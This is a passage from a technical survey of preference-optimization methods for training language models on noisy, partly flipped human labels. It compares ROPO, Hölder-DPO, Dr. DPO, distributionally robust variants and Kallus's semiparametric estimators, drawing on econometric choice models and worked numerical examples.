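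Filtering also removes prompts that may be valuable. To recover them, ROPO samples new responses to each dropped prompt, pairs them with the two original responses, and always treats the original as better. It then adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. No annotator has compared the responses in that pair, and it is the one on which the policy already agrees most with the assumed label.

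ROPO does not take a flip rate as input, but the developer has to choose what share of labels to drop. Liang and colleagues recommend 20%, based partly on Gao and colleagues' noise figures, which measure how often judges disagree rather than how often labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed share may remove too many or too few labels.

### Hölder-DPO and the pull of extreme labels

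Robust statistics offers another way to define tolerance, using the *influence function*, which measures how far a tiny share of bad data moves the fitted parameters. An estimator is *redescending* if the influence of a bad data point falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme. DPO is not redescending, because a label's gradient weight approaches 1 as the model contradicts the label more strongly.

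Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, build a redescending loss by replacing the KL divergence. Minimizing the DPO loss amounts to bringing the model's label probabilities close to the recorded ones in KL divergence. Their method, Hölder-DPO, uses a member of a broader family called Hölder divergences. Writing $\sigma$ for $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, the loss is

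$$L_\gamma(m) = -(1+\gamma)\,\sigma^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma^{1+\gamma}.$$

Its gradient weight is proportional to $\sigma^\gamma(1-\sigma)^2$, which vanishes as the model's contradiction of the label grows.

At the default setting, $\gamma = 2$, the loss is $2\sigma^3 - 3\sigma^2$. Adding the same expression for the reversed label gives −1 at every margin, so this version of Hölder-DPO is a symmetric loss, and the argument about constant flip rates applies to it exactly. Other settings behave quite differently:

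- At $\gamma = 1$ the loss is $(1-\sigma)^2$ minus a constant. With unlimited labels it learns the same margins as DPO, so flips shrink them just as much. A loss can be redescending and still give a biased answer when flips are common.
- Above 2, labels that agree with the model outweigh those that contradict it, so the model can hold on to its early mistakes. At $\gamma = 8$, if 64% of the labels favour a response but its margin is already below about −0.1, the labels together push it further down.

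Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier alignment method is redescending, but their comparison leaves out the sigmoid loss, whose gradient weight, $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, also vanishes for extreme labels.

The more unusual feature of Hölder-DPO is an estimate of how many labels are wrong. It relies on an assumption about the tails, namely that a correct model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. If flipped labels contribute almost nothing to the objective, what remains looks like the clean distribution multiplied by $1-\varepsilon$. The method therefore multiplies the model by an extra factor $\xi$ and solves for the value that fits best. If $\sigma_i$ is the model's probability for label $i$ and there are $N$ labels,

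$$\hat\xi = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^{\gamma}\big)\big(\sum_i \sigma_i\big)}{N\,\sum_i \sigma_i^{1+\gamma}}, \qquad \hat\varepsilon = \max\{0,\;1-\hat\xi\}.$$

If 80 of 100 labels have the same high probability and the other 20 have a probability of zero, $\hat\xi$ is 0.8 and the estimated flip rate is 20%. The method then flags the 20 labels with the lowest probabilities.

The assumption fails for close pairs. Suppose no labels are flipped, every reward gap is 1, and the model has learned the exact Bradley-Terry probabilities. With $\gamma = 2$, the formula still gives an estimate of 14% wrong labels. If training continues towards the minimum of the symmetric loss, where the majority's choice has probability 1, the estimate rises to 27%, which is the share of unflipped labels that go against the majority.

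This makes it hard to interpret the paper's most striking result, an estimate that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues found that many of the labels the method removed were for harmful requests where both responses supplied the information. An annotator who dislikes both responses may well choose between them almost at random, and the label would still record that choice correctly.

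Their controlled tests avoided the problem by starting from clear preferences. In a task on film reviews, a sentiment model supplied the true rewards, and the researchers kept only pairs with a reward gap above 0.1 and labelled the higher-reward review as preferred. The estimated flip rate was accurate when up to 20% of labels were flipped and too low beyond that. The estimates also depended on $\gamma$. With 40% of labels flipped, the estimate was 24% at $\gamma = 2$, 41% at $\gamma = 6$ and 44% at $\gamma = 8$, while the share of flagged labels that were really flipped fell from 93% to 83% and then 79%. Fujisawa and colleagues note that matching $\gamma$ to the true flip rate would work best, but a developer would have to know that rate already.

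### Preparing for the worst labels within a range

In *distributionally robust optimization*, the developer specifies a set of distributions that might have produced the data, typically all those within some radius of the observed distribution, and minimizes the highest expected loss over the set. The radius controls how much noise the method allows for.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, apply this idea to whole labelled pairs. Their method, Dr. DPO, allows any reweighting of the dataset within a given KL divergence of the original. The resulting loss is

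$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big],$$

where a smaller $\beta'$ corresponds to a larger radius. Wu and colleagues describe this as optimizing for the worst case, but their formula picks out the best case. It maximizes the log-likelihood over the set, which favours labels that the model already agrees with. Each label's gradient weight is the DPO weight multiplied by $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, apart from a common factor, so labels that contradict the model lose influence.

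At $\beta' = 1$, minimizing $-\log\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m)]$ over the full dataset is the same as minimizing the average of $\sigma(-m)$. Dr. DPO then has the same best policy as the sigmoid loss and tolerates flipped labels for the same reason. Dr. DPO is also redescending, contrary to the comparison by Fujisawa and colleagues.

Training against the true worst case over the same set would mean minimizing $\beta'\log\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m)^{-1/\beta'}]$. At $\beta' = 1$ the gradient weight is proportional to $e^{-m}$, so a label with a margin of −5 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a margin of 0. If that label is wrong, giving it this much weight is close to the worst possible response.

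DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, does compute a worst case, but takes the prompts and responses as given. Only the probability of the label can vary. If $q$ is an estimate of how often people prefer response 1, the allowed values $p$ satisfy

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho.$$

The highest loss comes from moving $p$ as far as possible away from what the model predicts, which gives the ordinary loss at $q$ plus a penalty on the size of the margin:

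$$q\,\ell(m) + (1-q)\,\ell(-m) + c\,|m|, \qquad c = \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

with $c$ capped so that $p$ stays between 0 and 1. With $\rho = 0.04$ and $q = 0.7$, the best margin is 0.44 instead of 0.85. If $q$ lies between about 0.4 and 0.6, the best margin is zero and the policy learns no preference. When the model ranks the pair the other way from $q$, the worst case raises $p$ from 0.70 to 0.79, so the pull towards the majority gets stronger.

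DPO-PRO needs an estimate of $q$, from several annotators or from an AI judge. With only one binary label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO becomes DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest then replacing the 1 with a slightly smaller number, but this means the developer again has a parameter to guess.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, obtain a penalty from single labels by allowing up to a share $\rho$ of each label's probability to move to the other response. The worst case adds the penalty only when the model agrees with the label:

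$$\ell(m) + \rho\,\max\{m, 0\}.$$

This loss matches conservative DPO at positive margins and plain DPO at negative ones. The loss on a single label is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or 1.39 when $\rho = 0.2$. TPO adds two worst cases for changes between training and deployment. One perturbs the numerical representation of each prompt, and the other gives more weight to groups of prompts with high losses. When labels are noisy, the second also gives more weight to groups with many flipped labels, because those groups have high losses too.

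Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, extend the idea to rankings of several responses. They use the Plackett-Luce model, which generalizes Bradley-Terry by choosing the best response first, then the best of the remainder, and so on. Their set contains every distribution over rankings that moves at most a share $\rho$ of the probability away from the observed ranking. The loss is

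$$(1-\rho)\times\text{loss of the observed ranking} + \rho\times\text{loss of the worst ranking}.$$

The worst ranking is always the reverse of the model's own order, so finding it requires sorting the responses once instead of checking every possible order. If three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the observed ranking matches that order, the ordinary loss is 0.72 and the loss of the reversed ranking is 3.72. With $\rho = 0.05$, the robust loss is 0.87. If the model's order is the exact reverse of the observed ranking, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss and the label keeps its full weight. With two responses, the formula reduces to Jian and Yang's.

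The table compares the weight each loss gives a label, meaning how strongly the label pushes its margin up. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy, so each row is scaled to give a weight of 1 at a margin just below zero.

| Loss | Margin −5 | Margin −1 | Margin 1 | Margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.99 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Sigmoid loss, or Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
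| ROPO with $\alpha = 14$ | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Hölder-DPO with $\gamma = 2$ | 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.001 |
| Worst-case label with $\rho = 0.2$ | 1.99 | 1.46 | 0.14 | −0.39 |
| True worst case over reweightings, $\beta' = 1$ | 148 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The tolerant losses reduce the influence of labels that contradict the model, while the worst-case losses keep or increase it and reduce the influence of labels that agree. On the pair with a reward gap of 1, a model trained with the worst-case label loss learns a margin of 0.34 without flips and 0.04 with 20% flips, compared with 1 and 0.57 under DPO. The margin shrinks so much because flips pull the recorded preference towards an even split, and the penalty in the worst-case loss pulls the model further in the same direction.

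That may be justified, because these methods have a different aim. A small margin keeps the policy near the reference policy, which is reasonable when users' preferences after release may differ from those in the data. Kim and colleagues defend the penalty by arguing that a model should be confident only where people are. But developers should not expect a worst-case loss to recover the clean preferences from randomly flipped labels. Jian and Yang say that TPO is not designed for random flips, and they expected robust DPO to handle them better, which it did.

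### A worst case without rewards

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, by Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), drops the assumption that every response has a reward. It starts from a table that gives, for each pair of responses to a prompt, the probability that people prefer one to the other. These preferences can form cycles, where people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Earlier work on *Nash learning* treats alignment as a game in which the policy is trained to win against the strongest competing policy.

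Ahmed and colleagues add uncertainty about the table. For each prompt they allow any table $p$ whose KL divergence from the estimated one, summed over all pairs, is at most $\rho$. Writing $\mathcal{P}$ for this set, $\nu$ for the competing policy and $\tau$ for the strength of the penalty, they solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\;\Big\{P_p(\pi\succ\nu) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

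All pairs share one budget, so the worst table changes the preferences where a small change hurts the policy most. Turning a 55% preference into an even split uses 0.005 of the budget, while doing so for a 90% preference uses 0.51, about a hundred times as much. This favors policies that rely on responses with clear leads. If the true table is in the set, the solution guarantees a minimum win rate, apart from the penalty terms. Solving the game exactly can be intractable, so the researchers solve an approximation that never overstates the guaranteed value, apart from a small adjustment that keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1.

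The guarantee depends on the radius $\rho$, which Ahmed and colleagues leave to experts or users to choose. They also suggest deriving it from the number of labels, using standard bounds on sampling error. A radius derived this way shrinks as the data grow, but the error from flipped labels does not. If flips cause a 73% preference to be recorded as 64%, the divergence for that pair alone is 0.019, however many labels there are. With enough data, a radius based on sampling error would exclude the true table.

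### When the flip rate depends on the pair

The proof for symmetric losses factors $1-2\varepsilon$ out of the average over pairs, which requires every pair to have the same flip rate $\varepsilon$. Nishimori and colleagues name this assumption as a limitation, since annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses. If pair $i$ has its own flip rate $\varepsilon_i$, its clean loss is weighted by $1-2\varepsilon_i$, so noisier pairs count for less.

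If every flip rate is below one half, the majority label on each pair stays the same, so a model flexible enough to fit every majority can still learn an optimal policy. The ordinary randomness of the Bradley-Terry model also meets this condition, because it makes a label go against the reward order less than half the time. The sigmoid loss can therefore tolerate noise of unknown shape and size if the model only has to learn the reward order.

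A symmetric loss can select the wrong rule when the model cannot fit every correct label. Suppose accuracy and length point to different responses in 100 pairs, and the accurate response is better in 55 of them and the longer one in 45. A model that can learn only one of the two rules should prefer accuracy. If annotators mislabel 20% of the first group and none of the second, 56 labels favour the longer response and 44 the accurate one. Every symmetric loss that depends on the labels only through these counts then selects the wrong rule, although no pair has a flip rate above 20%.

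The sigmoid loss also shares Unbiased DPO's weakness on hard pairs, since a correct label at a margin of −5 pushes the policy about 150 times less than under the logistic loss. The starting point of DPO-style training partly offsets this weakness. The policy initially equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero and every label starts near its maximum influence. A pair reaches the flat part of the curve only if training on other pairs moves it there. That can happen to unusual but correct preferences, which is one reason Liang and colleagues keep some of the logistic loss. The sigmoid loss's lack of convexity matters less for language models, because even the logistic loss is not convex in their parameters.

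The last objection is that these methods replace the unknown flip rate with another unknown, such as ROPO's filtering share, $\gamma$ in Hölder-DPO or the radius $\rho$. Wu, Qian and colleagues say plainly that the radius needs tuning. But tuning doesn't require clean labels. Accuracy counts each label as simply right or wrong, so it is itself a symmetric measure, and with a constant flip rate

$$\text{accuracy on noisy labels} = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\times\text{accuracy on clean labels}.$$

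When 20% of labels are flipped, a policy that agrees with 80% of clean labels agrees with 68% of noisy ones, and a policy at 75% agrees with 65%. A developer can therefore compare settings on held-out labels from the same noisy source and, with enough of them, identify the setting with the highest clean accuracy without knowing $\varepsilon$. The same condition applies as before, though, since in the example with accuracy and length the held-out labels would also favour the longer response.

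## The view that the noise distribution should be left unspecified

The sigmoid loss tolerates wrong labels because it recovers only which response the majority prefers. Training a policy under a KL budget also requires the relative sizes of the reward gaps. Kallus tries to recover these without assuming a logistic link, by estimating the link function from the labels too. The idea comes from econometrics, where it is about fifty years old.

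### Choice models without a noise distribution

Economists often observe only which of two options a person chose, such as driving to work or taking the bus. They typically use the random utility model, with a weighted sum of features such as cost and travel time in place of the reward. Powell (1994), in *Estimation of Semiparametric Models*, warns that maximum likelihood generally gives the wrong weights, even with unlimited data, if the assumed distribution of the shocks is wrong. A *semiparametric* model keeps the weighted sum but makes only weak assumptions about the shocks. Its estimates are usually less precise than those made when the true distribution is known.

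Economists found several ways to estimate the weights. Manski (1975), in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*, chose the weights that predict the most choices correctly. Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, maximized the likelihood over both the weights and every possible distribution of the shocks. Han (1987), in *Non-parametric analysis of a generalized regression model*, chose weights that rank people correctly, so that those with a higher predicted utility for driving tend to be the ones who drive. Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, made no assumption about the form of the choice probabilities, and in large samples their estimator is as precise as any can be without that assumption.

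Leaving the distribution unspecified reduces precision by varying amounts. In *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-free Estimators of the Binary* (1987), Cosslett derived limits that show how much information an economist loses by not knowing the distribution. Klein and Spady's simulations suggest the loss may be modest. However, in *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models* (2025), Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund describe Klein and Spady's estimator as very difficult to implement and poor in small samples.

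Economists want to know the weights themselves, but alignment needs only the policy that a language model's parameters produce. Kallus therefore asks what preference labels determine about the best policy.

### From the best policy to a single index

Kallus's target is the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest expected reward within a KL budget $\kappa$. The derivation begins as it does for DPO, by solving the formula for the best policy for the reward and subtracting. If $\beta^*$ is the coefficient that the budget determines, the reward gap is $\Delta = \beta^* t^*$, where

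$$t^* = \log\rho_{\pi^*}(y_1) - \log\rho_{\pi^*}(y_2).$$

Putting this gap into the random utility model gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = F\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) = F\!\left(\frac{\beta^* t^*}{s}\right) = \Psi(t^*).$$

The new function $\Psi$ is $F$ with its horizontal axis stretched or squeezed. Since $F$ was already unknown, the developer loses nothing by absorbing $\beta^*$ and the noise scale $s$ into it. DPO instead assumes that $\Psi$ is logistic.

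The number $t^*$ is the pair's *index*. Every policy implies an index for every pair, equal to the policy's DPO margin divided by $\beta$. Statisticians call this a *single-index model* because the prompt and the responses affect the label only through the index. If the language model can represent the best policy, some setting of its parameters gives the correct index for every pair. The developer can then search for a policy and an increasing function $\Psi$ that together fit the labels.

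If the language model can't represent the best policy, preferences still follow the index $t^*$, but no available policy implies it. Each of Kallus's methods then targets its own best approximation. These approximations may differ, and Kallus's theorems don't bound how far any of them is from the best policy.

### How additivity fixes the gaps

If the link $\Psi$ can be any increasing function, preference probabilities alone don't determine the relative sizes of the indices. A developer could replace every index by its cube and change the link to compensate. Every preference probability would stay the same, but an index that was twice as large as another would become eight times as large.

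If each prompt had only two possible responses, the labels could not rule this out. With three or more, the gap between the best and worst responses must equal the gap from best to middle plus the gap from middle to worst. Cubing the gaps breaks this rule. If the two smaller gaps are both 1, the full gap is 2, but $1^3 + 1^3$ is 2 and $2^3$ is 8.

Kallus turns this into a proof. Suppose that a candidate policy explains the labels as well as the best one does. Then some increasing function $m$ must turn the candidate's index into the true one for every pair. Because both indices add up across responses,

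$$m(u) + m(v) = m(u+v).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only increasing solutions are straight lines through the origin. The candidate's gaps must therefore equal the true gaps multiplied by a single constant.

The proof needs many different reward gaps, and three responses to a single prompt don't provide enough. Suppose the true rewards of three responses are 10, 9 and 0, and a candidate reward function assigns 10, 8 and 0. The true gaps are 1, 9 and 10, while the candidate's are 2, 8 and 10. Both sets have the same order, so some increasing link lets the candidate reproduce the true preference probabilities exactly.

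Other prompts reveal the error because they share the same link. On a prompt with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the candidate has to turn each gap of 1 into a gap of 2, so the gap of 2 becomes 4. On a prompt with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the gap of 4 therefore becomes 8. But the candidate also assigned 8 to the gap of 9 on the original prompt, so it predicts the same preference probability for gaps of 4 and 9, while the preference frequencies in the labels differ.

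The theorem requires only that the process that draws the pairs could have drawn any of the three responses to a prompt, so a dataset doesn't need three labelled responses for every prompt. When each prompt has a single labelled pair, the method relies on the language model to generalize from one prompt to another.

The labels leave one common factor undetermined, and the KL budget removes it, as it removed the noise scale earlier. Kallus also proves that the policy's error is at most proportional to the error that remains in the index after the best possible rescaling.

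### Fitting the link with a monotone curve

Kallus proposes three training methods, each based on one of the econometric estimators. *Profiled semiparametric preference optimization*, or PSPO, follows Cosslett. For every candidate policy, it finds the increasing link that makes the labels most probable and scores the policy by that probability.

The best link is easy to find with the *pool adjacent violators* algorithm. Suppose five labelled pairs are sorted from the lowest index to the highest, and their labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where a label is 1 if the annotator preferred response 1 and 0 otherwise. No increasing link can predict every label exactly, because it would have to fall from 1 to 0 between the second pair and the third. The algorithm replaces these two values with their average, so the fitted probabilities become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. These never decrease, so the algorithm stops.

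The log-likelihood of the five labels is $2\log 0.5$, or −1.39. A policy whose index sorted the labels as 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 would have a log-likelihood of 0, the maximum. Multiplying every index by ten changes neither the order nor the log-likelihood, so the method can't depend on the noise scale.

This example also shows that a model flexible enough to sort all the labels perfectly gets the maximum score even if many of the labels are wrong. Kallus's guarantee for PSPO excludes such models by limiting how complex the indices can be. Under that limit and the earlier assumptions, the learned policy converges to the best one as the number of labels grows, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

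The theorem also assumes that the developer finds the policy with the highest score, which nobody can do for a neural network. In practice, the algorithm alternates between fitting the link and taking several gradient steps with the link fixed. A fitted link made of flat steps provides no useful gradient, so Kallus smooths it. To train a language model, he also mixes in 5% of a logistic link and refits every 50 steps.

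### Estimating the link by regression

*Orthogonalized semiparametric preference optimization* (OSPO) follows Klein and Spady in using a regression instead of an increasing curve. Its predicted probability for each pair is a weighted average of the labels of other pairs with a similar index. The loss is the usual log loss on the pair's own label.

The prediction for a pair should leave out that pair's own label, since otherwise the label would help to predict itself. Leaving it out can produce extreme predictions in small samples. For example, the third of the five sorted labels above is 0 but both of its neighbours are 1, so a regression that used only those neighbours would give the recorded label a probability of zero and an infinite loss. Kallus therefore keeps all predictions slightly away from 0 and 1.

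The regression also leaves the sign of the index ambiguous because the curve doesn't have to be increasing. If a policy prefers the worse response on every pair, its index has the wrong sign, but a decreasing curve fits the labels as well as an increasing curve would with the correct sign. After training, the developer checks whether the index rises with the labels and reverses its sign if it doesn't.

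In return, OSPO has a convergence rate. Errors in the estimated link enter the bound only through products of small quantities, so a moderately accurate regression is good enough. Write $n$ for the number of labels. For policy classes with a finite complexity $v$, the policy's error shrinks roughly like

$$\sqrt{\frac{v\log n}{n}},$$

so halving it takes a little over four times as many labels. For richer classes the rate is $n^{-1/(2+p)}$, where $p$ measures the richness and lies between 0 and 2. Near the upper end, halving the error takes about 16 times as many labels. Such bounds say little about a language model with billions of parameters, which may have a complexity far larger than the number of labels.

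Kallus also suggests a simpler variant that estimates the link once, using an initial policy, and then holds it fixed during training. This would look like DPO with the estimated link replacing the logistic one. But it needs a good initial policy, and the natural source is PSPO, whose rate is unknown.

### Ranking pairs of pairs

*Ranking semiparametric preference optimization*, or RSPO, is based on Han's estimator and does not estimate a link. It compares a pair labeled 1 with a pair labeled 0 and checks whether the policy gives the first a higher index. The share of such comparisons in which it does is the AUC, or area under the curve. If all pairs share the same link, the true index has the highest possible AUC.

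The table scores three ways in which a policy might sort the same five labels.

| Labels sorted by index | Best increasing fit | PSPO log-likelihood | RSPO comparisons right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | −1.39 | 5 of 6 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | −2.77 | 3 of 6 |

Accuracy counts correct signs, so it compares every index only with zero. RSPO compares each index with those of all the other pairs, so it also uses information about how strong each preference is. In the earlier example, learned rewards of 10, 1 and 0 had the same order as true rewards of 10, 9 and 0 but led to a worse policy. RSPO can distinguish the two sets of rewards, which accuracy can't, because annotators agree more often on the pair with a true gap of 9 than on the pair with a true gap of 1, and the learned rewards reverse those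 gaps.

Sherman (1993) proved in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* that the error of Han's method shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ when estimating a few weights. Kallus obtains nearly this rate for policy classes of finite complexity, but the bound worsens quickly for richer classes. Under conditions that allow a comparison, the RSPO bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/12}$ for the class in which OSPO needs 16 times as many labels to halve its error. Halving the RSPO bound takes about 4,000 times as many labels.

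The AUC is a count, so it has no useful gradient. Kallus replaces the count with a logistic loss and calls the result *pairs-of-pairs DPO*, or PoP-DPO. With the preferred response first, pair $i$ has a label of 1 and a margin of $m_i$. With the order reversed, pair $j$ has a label of 0 and a margin of $-m_j$. A correct ranking requires $m_i > -m_j$, which is the same as $m_i + m_j > 0$. The two losses are

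$$\text{DPO:}\;\; \sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big), \qquad \text{PoP-DPO:}\;\; \sum_{i,j} \log\big(1+e^{-(m_i+m_j)}\big).$$

Kallus computes the margins with $\beta = 1$ and sets the scale afterwards through the KL budget. A batch of 64 labels gives 4,096 terms, and the training code otherwise barely changes. Reversing pairs assumes a symmetric link, which is reasonable if the interface shuffles the responses.

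PoP-DPO is the most practical of these methods, but it has lost much of the freedom that motivated them. If every margin could be set separately, its loss would be minimized when each margin equaled the log-odds of the preference, exactly as for DPO. But margins have to add up across responses, and log-odds do so only when the link is logistic. With any other link, neither loss can reach that minimum, and the rewards the two methods learn can be very similar. In the earlier example with true rewards of 10, 9 and 0, a noise scale of 1 and 20% flips, DPO learns rewards of about 1.61, 1.19 and 0, while PoP-DPO learns about 1.60, 1.18 and 0.

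Kallus states that the theorem for RSPO doesn't apply to PoP-DPO. Known results connect the logistic loss to the AUC, and in the worst case an excess loss of $\epsilon$ allows an index error of order $\epsilon^{1/4}$. But this excess is relative to the lowest loss that any margins could reach. When the link isn't logistic, no set of rewards reaches that minimum, so more labels can't bring the bound to zero.

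### Voting on which policy is better

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids the link differently, by learning only whether a small change to the policy is an improvement. The algorithm was designed for reinforcement learning in general, including robotics, so it doesn't depend on the formula that connects rewards to the best policy.

1. Draw a random direction $v$ in the space of the model's parameters, and create a second policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ is a small distance.
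2. Generate a batch of $D$ responses from each policy, and ask an annotator which batch is better on average. Repeat this $N$ times with new batches.
3. If the majority prefers the changed policy, move the parameters a short way along $v$. Otherwise, move them the same distance in the opposite direction.

A random direction $v$ is rarely the best one, but a small step along it raises the expected reward whenever $v$ points partly along the gradient, the direction of steepest improvement. Choosing the better of $v$ and $-v$ therefore raises the expected reward on average, in proportion to the length of the gradient. The vote works with any link function that is increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope where the reward gap is zero.

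Comparing batches is necessary because, without a known link, labels don't show how much better the preferred response is. Suppose one policy always gives a response with a reward of 1, and another gives a response with a reward of 5 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest, averaging 2. Even annotators who never make mistakes would prefer the worse policy's response in 60% of single comparisons. With batches of 25 responses from each policy, the better policy has the higher average about 97% of the time. But a person would have to compare the average quality of two batches, 50 responses in all, and Zhang and Ying concede that people may not do this accurately.

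They prove that the algorithm approaches a policy that no small change would improve. The expected length of the gradient at the policy it returns is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{F'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right),$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $H$ the largest possible reward, $T$ the number of steps and $F'(0)$ the slope of the link at a gap of zero. The last term covers policies too similar for batches of size $D$ to distinguish, and $\varepsilon_D$ shrinks at least as fast as $H/\sqrt{D}$. Halving either of the last two terms takes 16 times as many comparisons or batches 16 times as large.

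The number of parameters is a bigger obstacle. With a billion parameters and rewards between 0 and 1, reducing the first term to 0.1 would take 100 billion steps. This is an upper bound, so training may go faster, but Zhang and Ying tested small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

The choice of the distance $\mu$ still depends partly on the unknown noise. If $\mu$ is too large, the gradient no longer predicts which policy is better, and if it is too small, annotators can't tell the policies apart. The best value depends on the link and on $\varepsilon_D$, so the developer has to tune it.

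This algorithm can't use an existing preference dataset, because every step compares responses from two new policies. Training for 10,000 steps with ten votes each would require 100,000 new judgements, and training would have to pause at each step while the votes were collected. This is easy with a simulated annotator but expensive with people.

### Doubly robust alignment

A developer can also drop the reward altogether and maximize the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the reference policy. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate this probability with the help of a preference model $\hat g(y,y')$, which predicts how often people prefer $y$ to $y'$. For a labelled pair with $z = 1$ if the annotator preferred $y_1$ and $z = 0$ otherwise, their estimate is

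$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_a)\big] + \frac12\left[\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \frac{\pi(y_2)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right]\big(z-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big).$$

The estimator adds a correction to the preference model's prediction. The correction uses the model's errors on real labels and gives more weight to responses that the new policy produces more often. If the preference model is right, its errors average zero, and so does the correction. If the preference model is wrong but the developer knows the policy that generated the responses, the correction cancels the mistake on average. The remaining bias is at most proportional to the product of the errors in the preference model and in the model of that policy, so it is small if either model is accurate. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*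 (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar correction mainly to reduce the variance of a standard reward fit.

Random flips don't change the target of this method. They turn a win probability of $p$ into $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$ for every policy, so the same policy is still best under a fixed KL budget. But the target differs from expected reward. With true rewards of 10, 9 and 0, a noise scale of 1 and a reference policy that chooses evenly, the three responses beat a response drawn from the reference policy with probabilities of 0.74, 0.59 and 0.17. The gap between the top two is 27% of the full range in win probability, but only 10% in true reward. With a KL budget of 0.3, the policy's average true reward in this example is about 9.2, only slightly below the best policy's 9.28.

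### What an unknown link can absorb

Kallus's assumption of a common unknown link covers more kinds of noise than it may appear to. A constant flip rate is one of them, because the probability

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,F\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right)$$

still increases with the reward gap. It is equivalent to a random utility model in which, with probability $2\varepsilon$, a shock is so large that the reward doesn't matter. The developer doesn't need to know $\varepsilon$ or even that flips occurred.

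Pooled annotators with different noise scales are another case. No single logistic curve fits their labels, but the average of several increasing curves is also increasing. As long as the annotators share the same rewards and pairs are assigned to them at random, this average serves as the common link.

Gaps that could be determined with unlimited data can still be hard to estimate. Flips flatten the link for wide gaps, where it was already nearly flat. With a noise scale of 1, distinguishing a gap of 9 from a gap of 10 by direct comparison takes more than 100,000 labels on each pair without flips, and more than 500 million with 20% flips. Because gaps are additive, a wide gap can instead be estimated by summing several narrow ones, if there are responses in between. Kallus's rates assume that the link is never flat over the range of gaps in the data.

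### When the scale varies

All of this depends on a common noise scale. The more the scale can vary, the less one can infer about the gaps, even from rich comparisons and unlimited labels.

| Assumption about the noise | What the labels determine |
|---|---|
| Known link, one scale | Every reward gap in units of the scale |
| Unknown link, one scale | Every reward gap, up to one common factor |
| Unknown link, one scale per prompt | The gaps on each prompt, up to a separate factor for that prompt |
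| Unknown link, one scale per pair | Which response in each pair is better |

Under a KL budget, the top two rows lead to the same policy, so leaving the noise distribution unspecified reduces only precision. The other two rows lose information about the policy itself.

When each prompt has its own noise scale, preferences no longer follow the index that the best policy implies. This can't be detected from the labels, because a common link fits them all once each prompt's rewards are divided by its scale. Kallus's methods would learn the best policy for those rescaled rewards. On the earlier prompts A and B, they would wrongly infer a larger gap on A, as DPO does.

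A developer could make these scales cancel by setting a separate KL budget for each prompt instead of one budget for the average. The policy would then move equally far from the reference policy on A and B. That is better than moving further on A, but it prevents the developer from concentrating the changes on the prompts where the choice of response matters most.

Variation between pairs on the same prompt can produce preferences that no single index fits, and this is detectable. Under any common link and scale, if people prefer the best response to the middle one and the middle one to the worst, they must prefer the best to the worst at least as often as in the more one-sided of those comparisons. In Xing's example, they prefer the best to the middle 60% of the time and the middle to the worst 88% of the time, but the best to the worst only 60% of the time, so no increasing link can explain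 the figures. This test doesn't assume a logistic link, unlike the test of whether log-odds add up, but it needs many labels on the same three responses.

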